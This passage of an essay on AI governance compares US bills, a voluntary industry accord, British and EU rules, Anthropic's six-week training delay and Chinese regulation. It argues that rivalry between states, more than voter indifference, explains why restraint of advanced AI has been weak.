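Voters also give AI little weight when they decide whom to support. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name it. Some may not have believed the answer they gave, and others may have doubted that any politician could help. Whatever the reason, a member of Congress who ignores the danger has little reason to fear losing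 votes. This is the polling result closest to Jonas's complaint, though voters who want restraint but care more about other issues are easier to win over than voters who oppose it.

### Three bills and a voluntary accord

Congress was slow to respond. By mid-September 2026, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House of Representatives (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Proposals have become much stricter over the year, however. In June, a Democrat, Lori Trahan, and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, they and four other members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, under uniform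 national rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

By early December there were three major proposals, none of them law: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. California already has such a law, passed in 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

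| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval first | Models must meet government standards |
| Control over the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what most respondents told Quinnipiac they wanted. The regulator could make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. But the draft has only one Republican backer. Although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, most other measures would take 18 months to start, and leading companies release several new models a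 year.

Meanwhile the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors might find problems the companies have missed or hidden, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor and would face no legal penalty for leaving the accord.

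### Britain and the European Union

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). When Britain presides over the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, it will seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

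Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). This makes some sense, because Britain has few of the companies that build the most advanced systems. But the G20 cannot bind its members, and waiting for all of them to agree may take a long time.

The European Union shows that democracies can pass binding rules. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has covered general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been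 able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

But the Act does not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop the next one. European governments have also begun to loosen it. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, partly because companies had complained that the rules made it harder to compete. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a delay in May 2026.

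### One company's delay

A company can also restrain itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable AI.

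In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, gave a median estimate that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, around one-twentieth of the six weeks.

The six-week delay has little effect because other companies are still working, and a dangerous capability arrives when the first developer reaches it. If Anthropic would otherwise have been first by ten days, the delay would postpone that moment by at most ten days, and if a rival was already ahead, the delay would not postpone it at all. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller experiments, so it may make up part of the lost time.

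When Anthropic waits, it bears most of the loss, while everybody shares whatever safety is gained, much as in Hardin's story of the herders. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's model safer or encourages others to follow. If all the leading American companies waited six weeks, the world would gain most of that time, provided no Chinese company was less than six weeks behind. A pause longer than the American lead would let Chinese developers catch up, so unless China also slowed down, an American law could delay dangerous AI only by about the length of that lead.

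### China

The Chinese government has power over its companies that American regulators lack. In August 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online gaming a week, which reduced the income of some of the country's largest technology firms. If autocracies are better at restraining dangerous technology, one would expect China to have the strictest limits on advanced AI.

China's rules on what AI says to the public are strict. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the public must make sure that these products respect "core socialist values", and many must register them with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images and video have had to carry labels, some visible to users and others hidden in the file. In December 2025, regulators published draft rules that would require providers of AI companions to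 watch for emotional dependence and bring in a person if a user threatened suicide. Several of these measures protect people from real harm, and democracies might do well to copy some.

The same rules leave AI development largely unrestricted. The 2023 measures exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so developers can train powerful models without going through this process. None of these measures limits how much computing power developers may use or how capable their models may become. A national framework published in September 2025 lists the loss of human control over AI among its risks, but it is only guidance. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks and also promise state support for AI research and computing infrastructure.

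Chinese leaders want more AI. In August 2025 the central government launched its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, mainly because American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to chips. Beijing may also have slowed these companies a little in September 2025, when regulators reportedly told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. The aim was to help Chinese chipmakers, not to make AI safer.

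This comparison is unfair to China in one respect, because a country that is behind has less reason to slow down. Its leaders could reasonably think that the greatest danger comes from American laboratories, and they might act differently if Chinese companies took the lead. China has also called for international cooperation on AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a new world AI organization. So far, though, its government has used its power over AI companies mainly to protect its own rule and its industry, as one would expect from its record on coal and birth limits.

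### Why restraint has been weak

If short-sighted voters were the main obstacle to restraining AI, politicians who called for restraint should expect to lose votes, and their rivals should attack them for it. In August 2026 the news site Axios asked possible Democratic candidates for president about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on new data centres. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that about half did not reply and only two had expressed support, but almost no one criticized Sanders. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?"

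Voters still bear some of the blame, because so few make AI a priority. A politician who wants to act can find support for almost any rule, but not for any one regulator. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

Organized interests benefit from this indifference. A few companies and investors have much more reason to lobby than voters do, because strict rules could cost them billions of dollars while giving each voter only a small reduction in a shared risk. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to help AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. Hashim and colleagues expect spending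 on the 2028 election to be far greater. But spending does not prove influence, and the industry is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards, and some company leaders have asked for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

As an eco-authoritarian might point out, dictators can ignore voters and outside lobbyists more easily than elected leaders can, but the supporters they have to reward may own or run the companies that need restraining. In a democracy, journalists can at least find out who paid for a campaign, and voters can punish the candidate. In China the state itself invests in AI, and local officials compete to attract AI firms.

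Rivalry between states is probably the main obstacle to restraining AI. Trump has opposed slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. The EU weakened its AI Act partly for fear of falling behind, and Britain wants an international agreement before it legislates. Rivalry also explains why some rules are much easier to adopt than others. Requiring labels on AI-generated pictures barely affects a country's ability to compete, so any political system can do it, while only one of the American proposals would control the pace of development.

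Companies that want fewer rules may exaggerate the rivalry with China to make their case. American voters seem less persuaded by this argument than their president is. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of respondents called competing with China extremely or very important, while far more said the same of keeping AI under human control. But a government that ignored the race could still lose it, and its voters might then face a danger it could no longer reduce.

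Many voters want more restraint on AI than their governments have imposed, yet authoritarian rule is meant to overcome short-sighted voters. It would change how business interests gain power, but it would not end the rivalry between countries, because a dictator who fears a foreign competitor has the same reason to keep developing AI as an elected president. A single world government would end the rivalry, but Caplan considered that arrangement the most likely to become permanently totalitarian. Without one, rival countries have to agree on limits and check that they are kept.
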